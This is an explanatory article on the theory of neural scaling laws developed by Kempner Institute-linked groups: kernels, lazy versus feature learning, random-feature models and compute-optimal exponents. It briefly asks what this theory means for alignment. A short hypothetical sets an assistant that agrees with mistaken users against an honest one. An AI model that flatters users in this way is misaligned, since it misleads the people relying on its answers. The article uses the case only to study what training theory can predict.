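# The Kempner Institute's theory of scaling and training dynamics, and what it says about AI alignment

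## The Kempner Institute's theory groups and the ideas they use

The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence is a research institute at Harvard University whose members work on machine learning, neuroscience and their overlap. A few of its groups study the training of neural networks in roughly the way that physicists study matter. They write down a solvable model, a learning system simple enough that they can calculate how its error falls during training, and then check whether real networks behave the same way. Solvable models have had some success at predicting how a network's error depends on its size, data and training settings. AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend, also requires predicting how behaviour learned in training will carry over to situations not in the training data, and it is not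 obvious that a theory of error can do this.

Priscilla Chan, Mark Zuckerberg and their philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, founded the institute with a gift in 2021 and named it after Zuckerberg's mother and grandparents, according to the Kempner Institute's *About the Kempner*. Harvard Magazine's *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute* describes the $500 million gift as a "15-year investment". Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, announced that the money would pay for ten new faculty posts, computing equipment and support for students. The co-directors are Sham Kakade, a computer scientist and statistician, and Bernardo Sabatini, a neuroscientist. The Kempner Institute's *Mission, Vision & Values* gives its mission as understanding the basis of intelligence in natural and artificial systems and applying new AI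 technologies for the benefit of humanity. The mission doesn't mention safety or alignment. The institute's *Annual Report* (2025) does use the word "alignment", but often to mean the resemblance between a model's internal activity and a brain's.

Formulas about large networks have to be tested on large networks, so the institute's hardware matters for its theory. Its first cluster had 144 of Nvidia's A100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most neural network training), according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Timeline* (2026). The institute planned to have about 1,100 GPUs in 2026, according to its annual report. In *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, John (2026) gave the exact total as 1,144 and the speed as 1.79 exaFLOPS, or 1.79 billion billion operations a second, and reported that the work was due to finish that spring.

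### Members, associates and co-authors

Much of the theory comes from people whose main post is outside the institute. The institute's associate faculty are professors in other parts of Harvard. The two newest began three-year appointments in July 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Nada Amin, Sitan Chen appointed Kempner Institute associate faculty members*. Affiliate faculty are less closely tied to the institute and pursue research that overlaps with its own. Research fellows are early-career scientists in temporary posts, and graduate fellows are Harvard PhD students the institute supports.

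Cengiz Pehlevan, an applied mathematician, became associate faculty at the institute in April 2023, according to the Pehlevan Group's *Cengiz selected an Associate Faculty of the Kempner Institute* (2023). His group's website lists the institute as one of more than a dozen affiliations, so the group's papers are only loosely Kempner work. Two of his former students did much of the mathematics. Blake Bordelon finished his Harvard doctorate in 2025 and then spent a year at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications. He became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin in August 2026, but is spending the academic year at Cursor, an AI coding company, according to the Oden Institute's *Blake Bordelon*. Alexander Atanasov, a physicist, went from doctoral student to postdoctoral researcher in the group and then joined the investment firm D.E. Shaw, according to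 the Pehlevan Group's *Alumni*. Others, including Clarissa Lauditi, Mary Letey and Indranil Halder, have since taken up the work. The Pehlevan Group's *Publications* lists these three as first authors of papers on transfer learning, on learning from examples in a prompt, and on language models that judge other models' answers.

Kakade's group works closer to engineering. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which invited him to speak in 2026, summarized his earlier research as ranging from the statistical foundations of reinforcement learning to training methods for large language models. Two of the institute's graduate fellows, Alex Meterez and Depen Morwani, work with him on how the settings of a training run affect its outcome, and Meterez is also a member of Pehlevan's group. Alex Damian, who collaborated on that research as a Kempner fellow, is now an assistant professor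 at MIT (Lang, 2026, *Kempner Institute Co-Director's ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*). Other fellows studied training dynamics through language models. Naomi Saphra looked for abrupt changes hidden inside smooth training curves, and Eran Malach studied reasoning and reinforcement learning before he left for Apple. Samy Jelassi, Malach's frequent co-author, was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard but not a Kempner fellow.

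All of these people also write papers with researchers outside the institute. For example, Atanasov, Meterez and Pehlevan wrote *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2025) with Jamie Simon, who works at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Imbue. Harvard also does work in this area outside the institute. Hidenori Tanaka leads a group called Science of AI for Alignment in a separate Harvard programme on the physics of intelligence, according to MATS's *Hidenori Tanaka*.

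### Loss, gradient descent and generalization

A neural network is a function *f*(*x*; *θ*). It takes an input *x*, such as an image or a stretch of text, and computes an output by means of a long list of adjustable numbers *θ*, the weights. The loss, *L*(*θ*), is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. For a network that predicts a number, a usual choice is half the squared gap between output and target, summed over the examples. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeats one update:

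*θ*(*t*+1) = *θ*(*t*) − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*(*t*))

Here ∇*L* points in the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that decreases the loss fastest. The learning rate *η* scales the size of each step.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a long position paper, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), including Bordelon and Atanasov, observe that researchers know a network's equations of motion exactly and can record every weight at every step. They think the obstacle is complexity, because billions of weights interact nonlinearly and nobody has managed to describe the structure of the data simply. They propose the approach that physicists have long used: solve small representative cases exactly, take limits in which a large system becomes simple, and predict summary quantities instead of the behavior of each part.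 They call the resulting subject "learning mechanics".

The most important summary quantity is test loss, the loss on inputs that the network did not train on. A network generalizes when its test loss is low. In most of the theory, the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, such as other photographs from the same collection or other pages of the same kind of text. Low loss on these inputs does not guarantee low loss on off-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the training data did not contain.

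### Kernels and their eigenvalues

How does training on one input change the answer to another? Suppose that the network takes one gradient step on a single example *x*′ with target *y*′. The weights shift in proportion to the error, *f*(*x*′) − *y*′, times the gradient of the output at *x*′ with respect to the weights. That shift also alters the output at any other input *x*, by approximately

−*η* (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′) *K*(*x*, *x*′), where *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′).

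The quantity *K* is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs look to a learner. A correction at *x*′ strongly affects the output at *x* when *K* is large and has no effect there when *K* is zero. This kernel is built from the network's gradients and is called the neural tangent kernel. The network's architecture shapes it before training begins.

The kernel's values on *n* training examples form an *n*-by-*n* table, which has eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the examples that training shrinks without mixing it with other patterns. As long as the kernel stays fixed, each step multiplies the error in a pattern by 1 − *ηλ*, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the pattern's eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 0.01, a pattern with eigenvalue 50 loses half its error at every step, while a pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 needs about 138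 steps to lose half. Kernel learners therefore learn the parts of a task in a definite order, and may learn some parts so slowly that in practice they never learn them. For many common kernels, the broad, smooth patterns are learned fastest. Simon and colleagues cite work that uses this order, together with the structure of realistic data, to explain the well-known preference of such models for simple functions. How quickly the eigenvalues fall off also governs how fast the loss improves with more data or a larger model.

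### Lazy and rich training

All of this becomes exact if the kernel does not change, but the kernel depends on the weights, which change during training. In lazy training, the weights change so little that the network's internal features, and therefore the kernel, stay almost as they were at the start. The network then behaves like a fixed kernel method, and a closed formula gives its predictions on both old and new inputs. In rich training, which many papers call feature learning, the internal features change to suit the task, so the theory has to account for a kernel that changes as the network learns.

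One number can move the same network between the two. Simon and colleagues illustrate this by reproducing an experiment from 2019 by Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors, with a network of one hidden layer:

*f*(*x*) = (*α*/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x*)

The sum runs over *n* hidden neurons, each with input weights *w*ᵢ and an output weight *a*ᵢ. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The multiplier *α* scales the output. If *α* is large, tiny changes to the weights change the output enough to fit the data, so the network's features barely change. A small *α* requires the weights to change much more.

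In the experiment, a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with three, on two-dimensional inputs. At *α* = 30, the student's loss fell but its weights hardly moved. At *α* = 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons, so they reflected the structure of the problem. (Some papers instead divide the output by a constant *γ*, so a large *γ* means rich training.) Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to bending a material, which deforms elastically under a small force and keeps its internal structure, but changes structure under a larger one.

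Width has a similar effect, which depends on how the output weights are scaled. Theorists often let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity so that they can describe the neurons as a population. They must shrink the output weights as the network widens, or the output grows without bound. If they scale these weights by one over the square root of the width, each weight in the network barely changes, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output, and training is lazy. If they scale them by one over the width, the weights have to change more to compensate, and the features change. Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics, replaces the many interacting weights in such a limit with a few equations for their average behaviour over time. Pehlevan's group has used it heavily to study the rich case, in which the features change.

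Both regimes are relevant to real networks. Lazy models leave out feature learning, which seems to be what makes deep networks effective, so they tend to overstate how much data a real network needs. But Simon and colleagues also point to recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models, the further training on chosen examples that follows pretraining, takes place close to the lazy regime. If so, the simpler theory may apply at the stage where developers try to shape how a model behaves.

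### Dispositions, and three questions for each result

A disposition is a stable tendency of a trained model to behave in a certain way across many inputs, such as answering honestly. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of questions that each include the user's own opinion, and that opinion happens to be correct every time. An assistant that follows the rule "give the true answer" and one that follows the rule "agree with the user" would both answer every question correctly. They would have the same training loss, and the same test loss on further questions from the same collection. But when a user is mistaken, the first assistant would correct the user and the second would agree.

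A small calculation shows what it would take for a theory to settle such a case. Let the inputs be pairs of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂), let the two numbers be equal in every training example, and let the right answer be their common value. "Report *x*₁" and "report *x*₂" both fit perfectly, and they disagree on the input (1, −1). Now train the model *f* = *c*₁*w*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂*x*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are fixed and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ start at zero. Because the two numbers always match in training, gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio *c*₁ to *c*₂, and it stops when the model fits the data. On the input (1, −1) the finished model gives

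(*c*₁² − *c*₂²) / (*c*₁² + *c*₂²).

With *c*₁ = 3 and *c*₂ = 1, the output is 0.8, close to the first rule. If the two constants are swapped, the output is −0.8, and if they are equal, it is 0, which neither rule would give. The training loss reaches zero in all three cases. So a solvable model can in principle predict behaviour that the training data don't determine. In this lazy example, the prediction comes entirely from the kernel, *c*₁²*x*₁*x*₁′ + *c*₂²*x*₂*x*₂′. In rich training the constants would change, and the calculation would have to track them. A language model is much harder still, because it has no pair of labelled coordinates for truth and agreement.

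Three questions help to sort the theory by its bearing on alignment. The first is what the mathematics solves, since a formula for average loss in a linear model on random data is a different result from a formula for everything a network computes. The second is whether anyone has tested the prediction in realistic networks, such as a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on real text, and whether the numbers matched or only the shape of the curve. The third is whether the result predicts which of several behaviours consistent with the training data will appear on new inputs.

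Most of the theory is not designed to meet this last demand. Simon and colleagues write that researchers in their field mainly seek coarse aggregate statistics of learning, and an average over familiar questions does not distinguish the honest assistant from the flatterer.

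## A random-feature model that reproduces scaling laws

Researchers who train a series of models of increasing size usually find that the test loss falls along a smooth curve, and that a formula like this one fits it:

*L* ≈ *L*₀ + *c*₁ *t*^(−*r*) + *c*₂ *N*^(−*s*)

Here *t* is the number of training steps, *N* is the number of weights, and *L*₀ is the loss that remains however long training runs and however large the model is. A scaling law is a regular relation like this one between loss and model size, data, training time or compute. Developers use fitted scaling laws to choose how large a model to train on a given budget. The fits don't explain why the exponents *r* and *s* take the values they do, or why they usually differ.

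*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) derives a law of this form from a random-feature model, which trains only the weights on a fixed set of randomly chosen features. Because the features never change, training is lazy throughout, and the whole loss curve can be calculated. Earlier solvable models of scaling had mostly described networks at the end of training, while this one lets training time, model size and the amount of data all vary at once.

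### The teacher, the student and the training data

The model consists of a teacher, which generates the right answers, and a student, which learns to imitate them. Leaving out constant factors and noise, the teacher's answer to an input *x* is a weighted sum:

*y*(*x*) = Σₖ *u*ₖ *ψ*ₖ(*x*)

The functions *ψ*ₖ are the eigenfunctions of an infinitely wide network's kernel. They are the counterparts, over all possible inputs, of the previous section's error patterns for a finite training set. They are uncorrelated across inputs, and *ψ*ₖ has variance *λ*ₖ, so the value of a pattern with a large *λ*ₖ typically varies a lot from one input to the next. The weight *u*ₖ sets how much the right answer depends on pattern *k*.

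The student has no direct access to these patterns. It receives *N* random mixtures of them, and it learns one weight *w*ⱼ for each mixture:

*f*(*x*) = (1/√*N*) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (Σₖ *A*ⱼₖ *ψ*ₖ(*x*))

The numbers *A*ⱼₖ are random and stay fixed, and *N* is the size of the model. The mixing represents how a finite network's kernel is only a partial, distorted copy of the infinite network's. As *N* grows, the student's kernel approaches the teacher's. Bordelon and colleagues concede that the relationship between the two sets of features in a real network is generally unknown, and that they chose random mixing partly to keep the mathematics tractable.

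The student trains by gradient descent on the squared error over *P* random examples. Let *v*ₖ be the difference between the teacher's weight on pattern *k* and the weight that the student has in effect given it. The test loss is then Σₖ *λ*ₖ*v*ₖ², and in continuous time the differences obey

d*v*/d*t* = −(*A*ᵀ*A*/*N*) (*Ψ*ᵀ*Ψ*/*P*) *v*

where *Ψ* is a table of the patterns' values on the training examples. With unlimited data and an unlimited model, the random fluctuations in both matrices average out. Each difference then shrinks separately, as *v*ₖ(*t*) = *u*ₖ exp(−*λ*ₖ*t*). With finite *N* and *P*, the matrices mix the patterns. They also have limited rank: the first can act on at most *N* independent combinations of patterns and the second on at most *P*, so part of the teacher's function stays out of reach however long the student trains.

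No simple formula gives the path of each *v*ₖ in the finite case, and this is why the authors need dynamical mean-field theory. In a large system, the loss comes out nearly the same for every random draw of examples and mixtures, so they only have to follow two kinds of summary function. Correlation functions record how closely the errors at one time resemble the errors at another, and response functions record how much a small push to the errors at one time changes them later. The response turns out to depend only on the time elapsed since the push, so the authors can solve for it one frequency *ω* at a time. The result is that limited data and limited size each multiply every eigenvalue by a factor, *R*₁(*ω*) for data and *R*₃(*ω*) for size. The factor for data satisfies

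*R*₁ = 1 − (1/*P*) Σₖ *λ*ₖ*R*₁*R*₃ / (*iω* + *λ*ₖ*R*₁*R*₃)

and *R*₃ satisfies the same equation with *N* in place of *P*. Both factors are close to one at high frequencies, which describe early training. At the lowest frequencies, which describe its end, the factor for the scarcer resource goes to zero and learning stops.

### Exponents when time, size or data runs short

These equations hold for any eigenvalues and any teacher. To get scaling laws out of them, Bordelon and colleagues assume two power laws:

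*λ*ₖ ~ *k*^(−*b*) and *u*ₖ²*λ*ₖ ~ *k*^(−*a*)

The exponent *b* describes how quickly the patterns' variances fall off, and *a* how quickly their contributions to the right answer do. A larger *a* therefore means an easier task.

The exponents follow from a short argument. If the student has learned only the first *m* patterns, its loss is the sum of *k*^(−*a*) over all *k* above *m*, which is proportional to *m*^(−(*a*−1)). The value of *m* depends on whether time, model size or data is the limit. If time is short, the student has learned the patterns that take less than *t* to learn. Pattern *k* takes about 1/*λ*ₖ, or *k*^*b*, so *m* is about *t*^(1/*b*). If the model is small, *m* is proportional to *N*, because *N* weights can match only about *N* patterns. If data are scarce, *m* is proportional to *P* for a similar reason.

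| What limits training | Patterns learned | Loss falls as | With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, *t* | *t*^(1/*b*) | *t*^(−(*a*−1)/*b*) | *t*^(−0.67) |
| Model size, *N* | *N* | *N*^(−(*a*−1)) | *N*^(−1) |
| Examples, *P* | *P* | *P*^(−(*a*−1)) | *P*^(−1) |

For very easy tasks, with *a* greater than 2*b* + 1, the small errors remaining on learned patterns contribute more to the loss than the unlearned patterns do, and the exponent for model size and data becomes 2*b*. Bordelon and colleagues say natural data rarely meet this condition.

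On all other tasks, only the time exponent depends on *b*. The eigenvalues must have a finite sum, which requires *b* to be greater than 1, so on these tasks the loss falls more slowly with extra steps than with extra size. In the example, using ten times as many weights divides a size-limited loss by ten, while taking ten times as many steps divides a time-limited loss by about 4.6.

### Dividing a compute budget between size and steps

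Each training step costs an amount of compute proportional to the size of the model, so the total is *C* = *Nt*. With plenty of data, a developer who has a fixed budget wants to minimize the sum of the time term and the size term, *t*^(−*r*) + *N*^(−*s*), where *r* = (*a*−1)/*b* and *s* = *a*−1. Substituting *t* = *C*/*N* and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

*N* ∝ *C*^(*r*/(*r*+*s*)) and *t* ∝ *C*^(*s*/(*r*+*s*))

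In terms of *b*, the best size grows as *C*^(1/(*b*+1)), the best number of steps grows as *C*^(*b*/(*b*+1)), and the loss falls as *C*^(−(*a*−1)/(*b*+1)). The paper's appendix mistakenly gives the same exponent for size and steps, but the two exponents must add up to one because *N* times *t* is *C*.

For *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, model size should grow as *C*^0.4 and training steps as *C*^0.6, and the loss then falls as *C*^(−0.4). With 100,000 times as much compute, a developer should make the model 100 times larger and train it for 1,000 times as many steps, which would cut the loss to a hundredth. Increasing both by a factor of about 316 would do somewhat worse. If the two terms in the loss start out equal, it would fall by a factor of about 81, because the time term shrinks more slowly than the size term.

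Simulated students with between 32 and 1,024 features followed the predicted slope. The direction of the asymmetry also agrees with measurements on real networks. Bordelon and colleagues cite a small tilt towards training time in the 2022 language-model experiments of Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors, and a larger one in simple image networks. In their model, a near-equal split corresponds to a *b* only slightly above 1. They did not measure *a* or *b* for a language model, so the comparison with language models is qualitative.

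### Wider models, repeated data and ensembles

Researchers had also noticed that networks of different widths behave almost identically early in training and then diverge. In the model, a finite student's early loss differs from the infinite student's by an amount proportional to 1/*N*, whatever the task. This gap grows during training and eventually becomes the plateau *N*^(−(*a*−1)), whose exponent depends on the task. The paper simulates the model with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.25, values for which doubling the student's size halves the early gap but lowers the late plateau by only about 29 per cent. The plateau shrinks more slowly with *N* than the early gap does only when *a* is below 2. In the worked example, *a* = 2, so both shrink as 1/*N*.

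Reusing data separates training loss from test loss by a similar gradual process. The student's error on a training example equals the error it would make on a fresh example plus a memory term:

*e*(*t*) = *e*_fresh(*t*) + (1/*P*) ∫ *R*(*t*, *s*) *e*(*s*) d*s*

The integral runs over the earlier times *s* at which the student trained on the same example. The response *R* is negative because correcting an error on an example reduces later errors on it, so the training loss falls below the test loss. The gap is at first proportional to 1/*P*, and its later scaling depends on the task. It takes longer to appear with a larger dataset. If each step uses new examples, the memory term vanishes and the two losses stay equal. The batch size then adds noise to the loss but does not create a plateau.

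In simulations with 128 training examples, the training loss of students with more than 128 features fell exponentially towards zero while their test loss levelled off. Making them larger sped up training but brought less and less improvement on new data. Bordelon and colleagues show a comparable pattern in transformers trained on Wikipedia text. Wider transformers were always better when trained on 100 million tokens (word fragments) without repetition, but some wider ones overfitted and did worse when training had to repeat a set of only 5 million tokens.

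For the same compute, a single larger student does better than many small ones whose answers are averaged. Averaging removes the error that comes from each student's particular random mixtures, but not the error from patterns that every student of that size fails to learn. In 2023 the three authors, with Nikhil Vyas and others, had already found in experiments that averaging brings limited benefit on large datasets.

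### A test on image networks

The most demanding test used Wide ResNets, a standard type of image network, to tell animate objects from inanimate ones in CIFAR-5M, a dataset of several million small images. For networks of several widths, the authors computed the kernel before training and estimated the two exponents from it. The eigenvalues fell as *k*^(−2.0), and the share of the task that the first *k* patterns left unexplained fell as *k*^(−0.15), so *a* is 1.15. With these values, the formula gives a loss that falls as *C*^(−0.05). When they trained linearized versions of the networks, whose features cannot change, the results closely matched this prediction.

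With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Ordinary training, which lets the features change, gave substantially better exponents on the same task. The formula therefore matched the results for lazy networks but not for the networks that people use. Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a full explanation needs a theory of how the kernel evolves, which *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) began to develop.

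### The same results from random matrix theory

Other derivations have since reached similar results using different mathematics, which makes an error in the original calculation less likely. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) used random matrix theory to study ridge regression, a linear method that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The size of the penalty is called the ridge. The work received news coverage two years later, according to the Pehlevan Group's *A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026).

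Their central observation is that a limited sample has, on average, the same effect as a larger ridge. The final loss in the 2024 dynamical model gives a simple case. Take a very large student, no penalty and training that runs to the end. The effective ridge *κ* is then the solution of

*P* = Σₖ *λ*ₖ / (*λ*ₖ + *κ*)

and the average error on pattern *k* shrinks to a fraction *κ*/(*λ*ₖ + *κ*) of what it was at the start. The student therefore learns the patterns whose eigenvalues are well above *κ* and misses those well below it. For power-law eigenvalues, *κ* is about *P*^(−*b*), which puts the boundary near pattern number *P*, as in the short argument above.

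The S-transform, a function from the mathematics of large random matrices, produces such equations. In all the models in the paper, it also corresponds to the gap between training and test loss, so it can be used to estimate test error from training error. The paper also identifies a further scaling regime, in which the randomness of a student's features limits its performance even though it has more features than examples.

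Their analysis concerns the end of training. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) returned to performance over the course of training, using the same method, in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*. In a single derivation, they obtained the performance of linear regression, kernel regression and random-feature models under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The derivation reproduces known formulas and adds new ones.

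In textbook statistics, one part of the test error, the variance, grows with the number of parameters, but under scaling laws larger models keep improving. Kakade, the institute's co-director, and researchers elsewhere studied this conflict in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses a linear model that, like the student above, learns from a compressed version of its inputs and uses each example once. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends that kind of model to training with low-precision numbers, which saves compute but reduces accuracy somewhat.

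*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026), by physicists at the Jülich Research Centre and RWTH Aachen University, is the closest outside follow-up. They added weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and random noise at every step to the gradient-flow calculation of Bordelon and colleagues. They dropped the random mixtures, so their student and teacher have identical features and the distinctive limit on model size disappears. They split the test error into a bias, which is the average remaining error, and a variance, which measures how far individual runs scatter around the average. The variance grows during training, so the test error reaches a minimum and then rises. Their formulas relate the best time to stop to the eigenvalue exponent and the strength of the weight decay. They also found that the randomness of the data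 makes each pattern's error depend on its own past values, which slows learning.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2026), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, have meanwhile taken up regression from examples in a prompt.

### How much the assumed spectra explain

Bordelon and colleagues assume two power laws in their model and derive power-law scaling from them. A sceptic can fairly object that this explains the loss curve but leaves the eigenvalues unexplained. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), who are outside the group, strengthen this objection in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*. They show that, under a technical condition on the features, a closed formula that depends only on the feature map's eigenvalues closely approximates the test error of random-feature ridge regression. Choosing the eigenvalues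 therefore determines much of the outcome.

The equations work for any eigenvalues, but the paper focuses on power laws because several groups had measured them in the kernels of networks on realistic data. The paper also reports its own measurements on CIFAR-5M.

That is a reasonable defence of the model as a description. It uses two measured numbers to predict separate exponents for time, size and data, as well as the best division of compute, and these predictions could have failed. For example, on all but very easy tasks, the size exponent divided by the time exponent has to equal *b*, which anyone can measure from the kernel without training the network. The model is less complete as an explanation of scaling laws, because it does not explain why images or text should have power-law spectra, and it needs a new measurement for each combination of dataset and architecture. Bordelon and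 colleagues also mention rival accounts in which a network learns many separate skills and the loss falls with each one. A smooth loss curve alone would not be enough to distinguish the two kinds of theory.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Like most of the theory, this model gives the loss on new inputs from the same source as the training data. The loss can be very different on inputs from another source, as the worked example shows. If the student has learned only the first 100 patterns, the missing patterns account for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in the right answers on familiar inputs. If a new source makes the first 10,000 patterns vary equally and the rest not at all, the missing patterns account for about 90 per cent, because the teacher's answers still depend on them and the student's hardly do. The equations supply the remaining errors *v*ₖ needed for a calculation like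 this, but it also requires knowing how the new inputs are distributed over the patterns. Bordelon and colleagues did not attempt it. The patterns also have no labels for truth and agreement, so the scaling exponents don't indicate whether the assistant in the previous section would be honest.

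## How scaling changes when a network learns its own features

In a fixed-feature model, the kernel at the start of training determines the whole loss curve. When a network learns features, the kernel changes during training. On CIFAR-5M, its eigenvectors align more closely with the task over time, and the leading one comes to account for a larger share of the right answers. The fixed-feature formula is based on the starting kernel, so it predicted slower progress than ordinary training achieved.

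In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (ICLR 2025), Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan changed their earlier model just enough to let the kernel evolve, then recalculated the exponents.

### A student that can adjust its mixtures

The earlier student received *N* fixed random mixtures of the teacher's patterns and learned one weight for each. The new student has a trainable layer in between:

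*f*(*x*) = (1/*N*) *w*ᵀ *B* *A*₀ *ψ*(*x*)

Here *ψ*(*x*) lists the values of the patterns on the input, *A*₀ is the fixed table of random mixing numbers, and *w* lists the output weights. The *N* × *N* matrix *B* starts as the identity, which leaves the mixtures unchanged, and gradient descent then trains it together with *w*. A constant *γ* sets how fast *B* learns. When *γ* = 0, the features stay fixed and the model is the same as the earlier one.

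The paper's main text describes the same system as one in which training changes the mixing table itself, but a projection confines every change to the space spanned by the original *N* mixtures. Training can therefore stretch and recombine those mixtures, but it can't reach a pattern outside that space. Without this restriction, a student with a single feature could fit the teacher perfectly, and model size would have no effect on the final loss. Feature learning also leaves the exponent for model size unchanged because of the restriction, so this part of the result reflects a modelling choice.

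Because the student multiplies *w* by *B*, and both are changing, the equations are no longer linear. The effect of a small push now depends on when it happens as well as how much time has passed since, so the equations can no longer be solved one frequency at a time. Dynamical mean-field theory still gave a closed set of equations, and their numerical solutions matched simulated students with between 16 and 2,048 features.

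### Hard, easy and super-easy tasks

The number *β* measures how difficult a task is for the starting kernel. It equals (*a* − 1)/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the two exponents from the previous section. A lazy student's loss falls over time with exponent *β*, so a small *β* means a hard task.

The authors call a task hard if *β* is below 1 and easy if it is above 1. The boundary comes from the sum of the teacher's squared weights, Σₖ *u*ₖ², which is finite for easy tasks and infinite for hard ones. The student's output weights approach a limit on an easy task but have to keep growing throughout training on a hard one. An easy task is called super-easy if *β* exceeds 2 − 1/*b*. On super-easy tasks, the random choice of examples in each batch eventually controls how fast the loss falls, whereas on hard tasks it doesn't affect the exponent.

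Theorists often assume a finite sum because it makes their proofs work, but the authors argue that realistic data usually fall in the hard case. Their image tasks had *β* values of 0.30 and 0.075.

### Why the exponent rises on hard tasks

In a network with two trainable layers, larger output weights *w* make the layer beneath them learn faster, because each adjustment to that layer changes the output more. As *w* grows, the kernel grows too, and the student learns every pattern sooner. On an easy task *w* stops growing, so the student learns faster by a constant factor and its exponent stays at *β*. On a hard task *w* keeps growing, so learning continues to accelerate.

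To find the new exponent, suppose that the loss falls as *t*^(−*χ*). The kernel grows at a rate proportional to the error that remains, so by time *t* it has grown to about *t*^(1−*χ*). Adding up its effect over the whole of training gives *λ*ₖ*t*^(2−*χ*) for pattern *k*, where a lazy student would have *λ*ₖ*t*. The student has therefore learned about *t*^((2−*χ*)/*b*) patterns, and the rest leave a loss of *t*^(−*β*(2−*χ*)). This has to agree with the exponent assumed at the outset:

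*χ* = *β*(2 − *χ*), and so *χ* = 2*β*/(1 + *β*)

The authors also reached this value by successive approximation. For *β* = 0.5, the exponent would be 0.75 if the kernel grew as the lazy loss curve implies. That is too high, because the loss falls faster than the lazy curve and leaves less error to drive the kernel's growth. Correcting for this gives 0.625, the next correction gives about 0.69, and the sequence converges to about 0.67.

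| Task difficulty, *β* | Lazy exponent | Exponent with feature learning | Increase in steps to halve the loss, lazy | Same, with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (easy) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 (hard) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.2 (hard) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.075 (hard) | 0.075 | 0.14 | about 10,000 times | about 140 times |

Feature learning multiplies the exponent by 2/(1 + *β*), which approaches two as *β* approaches zero. On a very hard task the loss barely falls, so the error driving the kernel's growth stays almost constant. The kernel then grows nearly in proportion to *t*, and its accumulated effect grows nearly in proportion to *t*². Replacing *t* with *t*² doubles the exponent.

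Any positive *γ* leads to the same exponent, but the loss takes longer to reach it when *γ* is small. The loss follows the lazy curve until a time of about *γ*^(−1/(1−*χ*)). With *β* = 0.5, that is 1,000 units of training time for *γ* = 0.1 and a million for *γ* = 0.01. A network that learns features slowly could therefore look lazy if the experiment ends too early.

Faster training also changes the best use of a compute budget. In the previous section's worked example, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, the time exponent rises from *β* = 0.67 to 0.8. Given 100,000 times as much compute, a developer should make the model about 167 times larger and train it for 600 times as many steps, compared with 100 times larger and 1,000 times as many steps for the lazy student. The loss would fall to about 1/167 of its value, compared with 1/100 for the lazy student. More of the budget goes to size because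 the student needs fewer steps to learn as much as its size allows. When training repeats a limited set of examples, the exponent for the number of examples is the same as in the lazy model.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

The solvable student is linear in the patterns, and the authors saw no reason in advance to expect its exponents to hold for deep nonlinear networks. They first tried a task whose difficulty they could set exactly. The inputs were points on a circle at angle *θ*, and the target was a sum of waves, Σₖ *k*^(−*q*) cos(*kθ*). A larger *q* makes the target smoother and the task easier. They trained four-layer fully connected networks, with 512 neurons per layer, on new points at every step. For ReLU networks on tasks with *β* from 0.10 to 1.50, the loss curves closely followed the predicted exponents on both sides of the boundary.

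A second set of runs kept the target fixed and raised the ReLU function to different powers, which changes the kernel. The exponent changed as predicted. In this theory, difficulty therefore depends on both the task and the network, so the same target can be hard for one architecture and easy for another.

On images the match was less complete. A four-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, learned from MNIST-1M, a million handwritten digits produced by a generative model. The starting kernel gave *β* = 0.30, and the loss fell at about the predicted exponent of 0.46. On CIFAR-5M, with *β* = 0.075, a deeper residual network at first followed the predicted exponent of 0.14, but its loss later fell faster. The new formula is still much closer than the lazy one. The authors suspect that real networks build features outside the span of their initial ones, which their student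 model can't do.

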